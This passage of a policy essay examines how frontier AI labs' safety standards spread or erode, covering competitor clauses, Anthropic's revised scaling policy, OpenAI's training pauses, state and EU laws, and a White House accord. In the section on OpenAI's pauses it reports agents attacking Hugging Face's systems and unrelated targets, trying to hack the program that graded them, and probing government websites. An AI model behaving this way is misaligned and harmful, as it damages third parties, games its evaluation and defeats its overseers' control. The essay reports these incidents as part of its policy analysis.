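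How the labs handled the uncertainty is more suggestive. None had clear proof that its model had crossed the threshold, and a lab under commercial pressure could have waited for better evidence. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, and the other two then did the same. It would have been awkward for them to do less than a direct rival had just done with a comparable model, particularly as Anthropic had shown that the burden was manageable. Bengio and colleagues don't say whether this influenced them. Still, it is the most promising case of one lab's conduct spreading to others, though it involves only three labs and a safeguard that turned out to be manageable.

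A provision that weakens safeguards may have spread in the same way. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and colleagues found that Google DeepMind added a comparable clause in February 2025 and OpenAI did so in April. Neither lab's first framework had one, and the Seoul commitments did not call for one. The two labs may have copied Anthropic, or all three may have worried about being undercut.

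## What happens when a standard is costly and rivals do not match it?

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, when AI could also help prevent that catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments. By April 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had competitor clauses, which let a lab adjust its safeguards in response to what ordinary commercial rivals do.

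### What the clauses allow

Anthropic's wider exception of October 2024 applies when a rival has passed, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic lowered its own safeguards in response, it would also press for regulation in the United States to reduce the total risk to an acceptable level.

Williams and colleagues compare this with later clauses from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If another developer has a model with "high or critical capability" but no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, provided this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It promises to acknowledge the change publicly and to stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind was vaguer, writing in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt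 similar protocols". It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision on security, which lets it protect a model less if that model can do little more than publicly available models with weaker security.

At least six of the thirteen frameworks in the comparison measure risk against competitors' models in some way. For instance, Microsoft considers what open-weight models already offer, and Amazon asks whether its model gives more help than existing tools and public research.

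The 2023 wording resembled an accepted exception under the gold standard, which let a government suspend gold payments during a war and return to the old gold price afterwards. Everyone could see whether there was a war, but it is much harder to see whether a rival has passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The lab that wants to lower its own safeguards also decides whether this has happened.

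### The case for an exception

Anthropic and OpenAI both justify their clauses with much the same argument, that one lab's safeguard does little to protect the public if people can already get dangerous help from a rival's model. This matches the version of the two-lab example in which the danger remains until both labs adopt the safeguard.

Williams and colleagues find this intuitively reasonable. They add that companies may fear a competitive disadvantage because safeguards can be slow and expensive, though that reason appears in none of the frameworks.

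An exception may also make labs more willing to commit, because joining is less risky for a lab that expects to be able to leave. The Carnegie Endowment's primer suggested in 2024 that early voluntary commitments could contain "escape clauses" for use when a developer outside the arrangement was close to building more capable models.

### How standards could fall

To use a competitor clause properly, a lab has to establish that a rival's model has passed the threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering its own safeguards would add little to the total risk. All three are hard to establish. Labs struggle to tell whether even their own models have passed the threshold, and they know far less about other companies' models.

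A lab that overestimates what a rival's model can do, or underestimates the rival's safeguards, may lower its own safeguards without good reason. The opposite mistakes leave its safeguards unchanged, so errors in these judgements tend to weaken safeguards overall. Commercial pressure may also make a lab more willing to believe that its rivals are careless.

Williams and colleagues describe two ways the clauses could weaken standards across the industry. In the sudden one, a single defector gives many other labs grounds to lower their safeguards at the same time. They note that Meta weighs a model's benefits as well as its risks when deciding how to release it, and may therefore release some models with fewer safeguards. Labs that compare themselves with Meta could then lower theirs too. The interwar gold standard ended in a similar way, as each country that left made it more expensive for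 the rest to stay.

Risk can rise gradually, in what has been called the "boiling frog" effect. Suppose every lab regards a 10 percent increase in risk over its rivals as too small to matter. If the labs take turns raising the risk 10 percent above the previous lab's level, it more than doubles after eight turns, although no lab has done anything it considers serious.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer should prevent this, but only if OpenAI can tell how protective the other developer is. Suppose two labs' safeguards both score 100 on some scale, each lab can see only 90 percent of the other's protection, and each aims to be one point above what it sees. The labs then take turns lowering their protection, each believing it is still the more careful of the two. The first sees 90 and drops to 91, the second sees 82 and drops to 83, and the first then sees 75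 and drops to 76.

Other industries rarely use competitors as a baseline in this way. European transport regulation includes a principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art, which makes companies match good practice, whereas a competitor clause lets a lab move towards bad practice. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They conclude that labs should not treat the clauses as best practice without much more analysis and public debate. The danger they describe was still mostly hypothetical when they wrote in October 2025, and they give no example of a lab lowering a safeguard under one of these clauses.

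### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Four months later, Anthropic changed its policy, making the competitor clause largely unnecessary. It had previously committed "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, replaces that general promise with a list of the company's own plans and a list of its recommendations for the industry.

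Anthropic presented this as a response to a collective action problem. If one lab paused to add safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement, Anthropic said it had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence turned out to be too ambiguous to make a strong public case. It added that American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that the strictest safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, a research organisation, describes the highest level on its security scale for model weights as "currently not possible". That level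 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers. Anthropic considered defining its future safeguards so that they would be easy to meet, but decided that this would go against the spirit of the policy.

The first two problems explain why others had not followed Anthropic. Only the third affects whether Anthropic could keep its own promise. It could still have kept it by stopping when it couldn't build a safeguard, but then it probably could not have stayed at the frontier.

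The table below compares the two lists.

| If AI systems can | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its present safeguards | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
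| Help expert teams to make weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Extend its present safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same case for well-resourced attackers, which would probably need RAND's second-highest security level |
| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, and on its monitoring | Make a strong case that the systems will not do so |
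| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and assess its models' alignment | Make a strong case covering attackers backed by leading states, insiders and the AI systems themselves |

Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its own recommendations in the first and third rows. It makes no such prediction for the other two rows, which call for the most expensive safeguards, and there it commits only to doing less than it recommends. The company still expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but a lab can do that and fall well short of what it says is needed.

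### Disclosure in place of a promise

Anthropic added two requirements in version 3.0. The first is a risk report every three to six months, covering all its released models and any internal ones that add significant risk. Each report must set out the threats, test results and safeguards, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. The second is a roadmap of public goals. One goal is to find weaknesses in its safeguards more effectively than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments, but that it will grade its own progress and try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it.

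If Anthropic judges the industry's total risk to be high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must now describe in its risk report how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how this affected the decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must also approve the report. The comparison requirement answers one of the complaints by Williams and colleagues, who found that labs did not explain how they would make such comparisons.

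Outside review is more limited. Anthropic must have its report reviewed only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–24 rate, into one year. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their criticisms. But Anthropic decides whether a model is that capable, and in February it said that its current models did not require a review.

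### Promises that depend on rivals

Version 3.0 also contains three commitments about competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will match or exceed their level of protection and delay as needed to do so.
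- If it has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it. It will not necessarily delay anything.

The old clause set a strict standard but let Anthropic relax it if a rival was careless. The new commitments set a less demanding standard, which Anthropic tightens if its rivals are careful or far behind. In principle this is a better way to spread safeguards, because a rival's carelessness no longer triggers a change in Anthropic's policy.

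The two commitments to delay may seldom apply. Amodei has written that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence of a long lead. The second commitment requires evidence about every relevant competitor, so Anthropic is released from it if even one holds out. Similarly, at the Paris conference of 1867, several countries offered to change their coins once their neighbours did, but none changed them.

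The third commitment comes closest to a standard that spreads by matching. If every lab made it, a good and affordable safeguard introduced at one lab should spread to the rest. Labs would have room to improve, since Stelling and colleagues found that even the best framework fell well short of the labs' best practices combined. But the commitment covers only safeguards that Anthropic can match cheaply, and rivalry matters most for the expensive ones.

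### Was it a mistake?

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer and later joined Anthropic, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that voluntary policies can shape regulation without being ironclad, because a government can more easily require a safeguard that many large developers already use or agree is important. He had hoped that governments would treat voluntary practice as a minimum if the political will to reduce AI risk became strong.

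There is some evidence for this. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks of the kind it introduced. But publishing a framework is cheap, and the argument is less convincing for an expensive safeguard that no lab will adopt first.

Critics thought Anthropic had given up something valuable. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* describes the change as the end of an experiment in voluntary self-government, leaving "no commitments, only statements of intent". It concedes that Anthropic had reserved the right to change its policy and that ending the experiment was better than pretending it worked. But by Anthropic's own account, the old commitments had pushed it to build better safeguards, such as its classifiers for dangerous biology. The essay also argues that a company should say so if its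 commitments depend on what others do. At least one outsider who had discussed the earlier policy with Anthropic employees said they had not described it as conditional.

Anthropic still has to publish risk reports, protect staff who report violations and keep its present safeguards against biological misuse, so the claim that no commitments remain goes too far. But the critics are right on the central point that, outside the two competitor scenarios, the policy does not oblige Anthropic to stop when its safeguards fall short of what the policy recommends.

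How much this matters for other labs depends on which model of the race is more accurate. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that commits to full precautions leads its rival to take more care, but only if the rival believes the commitment. Anthropic would lose that influence by dropping its promise. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms can keep to a safe pace if each expects the other to respond to its actions. Promises that depend on what rivals do suit that situation better than an unconditional promise, provided that the rivals make similar promises and each can see what the others are doing.

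Anthropic revised the policy four more times, up to version 3.4, but does not seem to have restored the old structure. It still introduced the policy as a "third iteration" built around recommendations for the whole industry.

### OpenAI's pauses

In the months that followed, OpenAI provided the clearest examples of a lab stopping work for safety. In July 2026, during a test of one of its models, AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes a swarm of agents attacking targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack the program that graded them.

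On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had slowed its training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own framework.

According to Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a Chinese business report, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. Some of the work had resumed by the time of the announcement, but the largest planned run was still on hold while OpenAI tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later models.

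OpenAI now monitors the training and testing of its more capable models, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It estimates that this new safeguard takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A rival without the monitoring could put that much computing power into a better model.

The pause came at a bad time commercially. Liu reports that OpenAI's revenue grew 18 percent from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was above $11.5 billion. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, participants who fell behind took more risks, but OpenAI slowed down while it was behind in revenue.

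OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the company's second pause in three months.

These pauses suggest that a lab will bear a substantial cost without waiting for its rivals. They are weaker evidence that restraint spreads from one lab to another, because OpenAI had its own reasons to pause. A company whose agents attack other people's computers risks lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, so it gains from preventing a repeat whatever other labs do. Safeguards that mainly benefit people outside the company are the ones that most need a common standard.

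Outsiders also had trouble judging what the August pause meant. Some online commenters suspected it was marketing, and others asked whether "paused for safety" might become a standard excuse for a training run that was going badly. Liu notes that it is hard to tell a real safety pause from a bad run from outside OpenAI.

### From agreement to action

In his September essay, Amodei treated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident as a problem for the whole industry. Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents, and he thought every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it. He also worried that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling more capable ones, but that an extra year or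 two now could greatly reduce the danger.

He divided his plan by how much coordination each step required. Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators without waiting for rivals to do the same. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress would require coordination among companies in democratic countries, and some of that coordination would need government help for legal reasons. The last step was coordination with authoritarian governments.

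Rivals including Altman and xAI owner Elon Musk quickly voiced support, according to CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026). Under the essay's proposal, they would slow down only as part of a group.

### The November statement against Anthropic

Two months later, on 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cited its February decision to drop the promise to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, along with some people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

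The statement is relevant to Amodei's "Race to the Top", which depends on careful labs having a better reputation. Anthropic had the best overall grade in that summer's AI Safety Index, yet the statement singled it out. A lab that makes a strong promise and withdraws it may suffer more than one that never made it, which would give other labs a reason to promise less.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei partly replied to this. He admitted that Anthropic had made many mistakes in handling the tension between leading the field and speeding it up. But he wrote that it had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and that its record supported the strategy. He still thought that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might develop it first and because he believed AI could be built safely. He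 said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that a lab which races to the frontier to set an example draws others into the race to the frontier as well as the race to match its example. He argued that this is not worthwhile if the example is inadequate, as he thinks Anthropic's is. He also questioned Amodei's evidence from recruits. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice it is known to value, which would lead the companies they turned down to overestimate how much recruits care about that practice.

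### A six-week delay

In the same essay, Amodei announced the most burdensome restraint Anthropic had yet described. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and Amodei wrote that it acted "proactively", without any incident or credible concern about one. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

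Anthropic will also move more than 100 technical staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). It had already moved dozens, according to the Chinese news report *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (ifeng, 2026), and will delay its next model further if its security and alignment work is not good enough by January.

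Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. The delay is meant to slow the feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could get longer over time.

The delay therefore differs from OpenAI's pauses, which followed dangerous behaviour by its models. It also goes beyond version 3.0 as it stood in February, which would have required a delay only if Anthropic had a clear lead or all its competitors had strong safeguards. A lab can evidently do more than it has promised, but that version would not require it to do so again.

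Commenters on StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how much the announcement meant. One wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of their training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a false claim this public. A third pointed to the transfer of researchers, which is expensive and harder to explain as part of a normal cycle. The evaluators Anthropic has let in could settle the question if they are free to report what they find.

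### How much time does it buy?

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that a six-week delay will put off dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. One reason the effect is so small is that Anthropic has not stopped its research, so its staff can keep finding better methods and use them when training begins.

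The 14-day wait should have a larger effect than the one-time training delay if Anthropic keeps it up, because it applies to each new frontier model. Lifland estimates that if the wait lasted throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These are medians of wide ranges, and the forecasters' model relies on assumptions about a process that nobody has observed.

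Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks. Amodei is measuring how much Anthropic would lose, which could be much of its few months' lead, while Lifland is looking at how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. A lab that slows down alone can lose a great deal and delay those capabilities very little. The result from Gan's model was more hopeful, with one lab's restraint achieving about a quarter of what a common rule would, but the lab in that model slowed its research for years.

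But Anthropic delayed mainly to improve security and alignment, and the gain of two to three days does not include the benefit of a model that is harder to steal or less likely to misbehave. If the six weeks greatly improve security or alignment, the delay could be worthwhile even if it barely changes the date.

The delay may also hurt Anthropic less than it seems. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. If so, Anthropic was giving up less ground to its main rival. Investors did not seem alarmed either. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. The shares had been on the market for less than two weeks, though, and one morning's price is weak evidence of how much a longer delay would hurt the company.

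### What rivals did next

OpenAI responded the same day with an essay in which Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, called on AI companies to agree on safety standards for superintelligence and to limit how far it could surpass human intelligence, ifeng reports. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, also describes OpenAI as echoing the call for guardrails. But a company can ask for common rules without accepting a delay of its own.

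If another lab now delays a model, it may not be following Anthropic, since OpenAI had already paused twice for other reasons. A rival adopting the 14-day wait would be stronger evidence of Anthropic's influence, because Anthropic introduced that specific practice without an incident forcing it, and a rival would have little reason to choose the same arrangement independently. By early December it was too soon to expect this.

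Amodei proposed a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, rather than relying on other labs to follow voluntarily. A government agency could extend the wait. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He makes the generous assumption that the requirement would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. He would still prefer a longer wait. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is too short for that without an international agreement.

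The waiting period Amodei wants for everyone is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has accepted for itself. The difference gives a rough idea of how long the company is willing to wait while its rivals don't have to.

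## What could make rival labs need a common standard?

Rival labs adopt one another's standards when doing so benefits them. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI models to outside tools such as calendars, databases and code repositories. OpenAI announced support for it in March 2025 and Google DeepMind in April, and Microsoft added it to several products that spring, though no government had asked them to. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to a new foundation that it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

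### Why a protocol spreads and a safeguard mostly doesn't

MCP has the kind of network effect that drew countries to gold. Suppose there are 5 AI models and 200 tools. If every pair needs its own connector, developers have to write 1,000 of them. With a common protocol, each lab and each tool maker implements it once, for 205 implementations in all. A sixth lab can then reach all 200 tools by adopting the protocol. A lab that stays out has to write its own connector for each tool or do without it, so it loses more as more tools use the protocol.

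The protocol was also free, and Anthropic's rivals lost no customers by using it. A connector that breaks the rules doesn't work, so nobody had to inspect the labs to check that they complied. Far fewer people used Anthropic's models than OpenAI's in 2024, so Anthropic's willingness to share the protocol fits Katz and Shapiro's finding that small firms tend to favour compatibility.

Most safeguards have none of these advantages. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons works no better for a lab's customers once a rival has one too, and most of the added safety goes to the public.

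Some safeguards are exceptions because they depend on different companies' systems being able to read one another's output. One example is Content Credentials, a format for recording where an image came from. A news site can use one checking tool for every image generator that follows the format, so each new generator makes the tool more useful. Google joined the steering committee of the group behind the format in February 2024, and OpenAI joined that May. Labs may also come to need a common way for AI agents to identify themselves to other companies' systems. But neither standard would stop someone from stealing a model's weights or getting its help with a weapon.

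A popular protocol might also spread safety rules. MCP's specification says developers should get the user's consent before a model uses a tool, but it also says the protocol can't enforce this. The first version had no standard way to check who was allowed to use a tool, and a revision added one four months later. So far the protocol has spread because it makes connections work, and it is unclear how closely products that use it follow the advice on consent.

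### Buyers, insurers and investors

A large customer could penalize labs that hold out by refusing to buy from any lab without a given safeguard. In the two-lab example, any penalty above 1.5 made both labs adopt the safeguard. The customer's contract could set the content of a standard, and it could also govern the labs' conduct if it gave the customer a right to inspect.

So far, buyers seem to have encouraged common procedures more than specific safety requirements. Companies can earn a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and show it to customers. Amazon's cloud business was certified in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025. The certificate means an outside assessor found a working system for managing AI risks. The standard doesn't require a capability threshold for biological weapons or any particular level of security for model weights.

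Governments have more reason than other buyers to care about harm to the public, but the American government has used its purchasing power for other ends. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to buy only language models that met its principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. That July, the Defense Department had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, when xAI had published only a draft of its safety framework.

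Early in 2026 the Defense Department penalised Anthropic for being strict, labelling it a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic went to court. Those limits were terms of use, separate from its safety framework, but the dispute gave other labs no reason to think that their largest potential customer rewards restraint.

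Insurers have a more direct interest in safeguards, because they pay when safeguards fail. For this reason, American fire insurers helped fund the testing of electrical equipment in the 1890s. An insurer that charged careless labs more, or refused to cover them, would penalise hold-outs whatever other labs did. It could also police labs' conduct by inspecting them before covering them and rejecting claims from those that had broken their promises.

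Many insurers have instead been trying to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An insurer that uses these clauses no longer has a reason to ask about safeguards. A few specialist firms, including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, do tie cover to testing, but they mainly serve businesses that use AI agents rather than the labs that train the models. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. Little public evidence shows what, if anything, the insurers asked for in return.

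Insurance would not fully address the largest risks even if insurers were willing to sell it. Suppose a lab worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the lab can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $500 million. It would not pay a premium that reflected the full expected damage unless a law required it to.

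Investors might reward a careful lab with cheaper capital, much as some governments hoped that joining the gold standard would get them cheaper loans. Most of the evidence is about what companies disclose. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72 percent of the companies in the S&P 500 share index reported at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12 percent in 2023. Most of those companies use AI but don't build frontier models. Disclosure rules also penalize misleading statements rather than weak safeguards. A lab that sells shares to the public therefore has a reason to describe its safeguards accurately, but its lawyers may advise it to promise less.

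### What the laws require

A law can penalise every hold-out at once, without waiting for a leader. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington policy institute of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026, found four demands in all of them. A developer must have a safety framework, publish it at least in part, assess its models' risks and take steps to reduce them. Four sets of rules with legal force, or with a law behind them, now matter most:

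| Rule | Whom it covers | When it applies | Main duties besides having a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models offered in the EU | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Report on each model to the EU's AI Office; use outside evaluators in many cases |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | January 2026 | Report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
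| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | January 2027 | Report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Pay for an independent audit every year |

California's law requires a company to explain how it sets its thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches one, but the company chooses the thresholds, so two labs could set very different ones and both comply. However, a company can be fined for breaking its own published framework.

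This gives labs an incentive to write less demanding frameworks. Breaking a promise to pause, for example, would have put a lab's reputation at risk in 2025, but in California it would now also carry legal risk. Anthropic dropped its promise less than two months after the law took effect. The company gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law influenced its decision, but any lab revising its framework now has to consider how a court might interpret it.

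The EU's code is more specific about what a framework must contain. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical and biological weapons and similar threats, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. A framework with no threshold for biological weapons, like Cohere's, would not satisfy the code for a model that the code covers. Developers still define their own risk levels and decide which are acceptable, but they must justify these choices to the AI Office. Signing the code is also voluntary. Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that it does.

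The EU can impose much larger fines than California. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, or $1 million about every 11 minutes. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be roughly $1.4 billion for a company earning at that rate. The American fines are probably too small to change a lab's decision about an expensive safeguard, unless the bad publicity costs the lab much more.

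### Laws that follow the labs

The American laws mostly require what leading labs were already doing, apparently because stricter proposals failed, as CSIS concludes from its comparison of the bills. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and none of the later state bills that CSIS compared includes this requirement. New York's legislators removed compulsory outside evaluation from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. California's legislators added it to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final version, which only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

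This supports Holden Karnofsky's argument that voluntary practice can prepare the way for regulation, which binds the other labs whether or not they gain from matching the standard. But legislators found it much harder to require anything the industry had not already accepted.

Illinois is the exception, since few labs had promised yearly outside audits before its law required them. A Massachusetts proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. The proposal put Anthropic at odds with other large technology companies, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic, which already has embedded evaluators, was presumably more willing to accept it. A leading lab that has paid for a safeguard can have a commercial interest in a stricter common standard, because the law would make its rivals pay for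 the safeguard too.

### The Brussels effect

A law in one place can also change what companies do elsewhere. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect", because companies often follow EU rules worldwide. Bradford gave five conditions for it. The EU needs a large market, the expertise and powers to enforce its rules, and the will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as sales to European consumers. And following one standard everywhere must be cheaper for a company than making a separate version for Europe.

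That last condition often determines whether a lab follows an EU rule worldwide. Suppose following the rule everywhere costs $3 million more than following it only in Europe. If maintaining a separate European version costs $5 million, the lab will follow the rule everywhere. If a separate version costs only $1 million, the lab will follow the rule only in Europe.

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the idea to AI in a 2022 report for GovAI. They distinguished a de facto effect, where companies change their products worldwide, from a de jure effect, where other governments copy the rules. They thought both were likely for parts of the EU's planned regime, and the de facto effect especially so for large American companies selling systems the EU classed as high-risk. A rule is more likely to spread if it affects an early stage of development, because a company that wanted to avoid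 it elsewhere would have to do much of the work twice from that stage on.

For frontier models, this probably divides safeguards into those a lab would apply everywhere and those it could limit to one region. A lab trains one very expensive set of weights, so it makes little sense to change the training only for Europe. It also makes little sense to protect the weights only for Europe, because a thief who steals them in California has also stolen the European version. But a lab can easily switch a filter on or off depending on where the customer is, and it can keep a model out of Europe. In 2024 Meta's licence barred people and companies based in the EU from using some of its Llama models that could interpret images.

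There are also signs of a de jure effect. DeepSeek's new policy resembles the EU's code, and American state laws share the code's basic structure. It is unclear whether Europe caused the resemblance, because several labs had published frameworks before the EU finished its code, and the people drafting it could draw on them. The EU may therefore be spreading a standard that METR and the labs started, while adding legal duties that the labs could not impose on one another.

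CSIS finds that the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. If the full Brussels effect were at work, labs would follow the EU's rules everywhere, but there is little public evidence so far on whether they do. A lab can easily publish the same framework in every market because it is a document, so doing this is weak evidence that the lab's safeguards are also the same worldwide.

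### An accord and its auditors

The United States had no comparable federal law by early December 2026. It had the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. President Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies agreed to introduce "robust internal controls", have an outside auditor assess them and set up a board committee to consider the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". According to the accord's text, it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

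The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

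An audit is a good way to check a lab's conduct, because the auditor can look inside the company and rivals cannot. But the auditor needs a standard to compare the company against. Financial auditors use accounting rules that many companies share. Under the accord, each lab will hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. Those standards are "internal", which seems to leave each company to write its own, so six labs could each pass an audit against a different standard.

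The White House statement gives some idea of the accord's content. It says controls should make sure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by the Jerusalem Post. This aim responds to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face and is narrower than most safety frameworks. Labs have their own reasons to prevent such incidents, so this may be the part of the accord that needs the least outside pressure.

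Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The same six signatories set the December dates, so Microsoft and Amazon had apparently felt too little pressure to join in the two months since. Microsoft's framework has all nine of METR's common elements, so staying out doesn't necessarily mean a company is careless. But their absence suggests that companies do not yet lose much by staying out.

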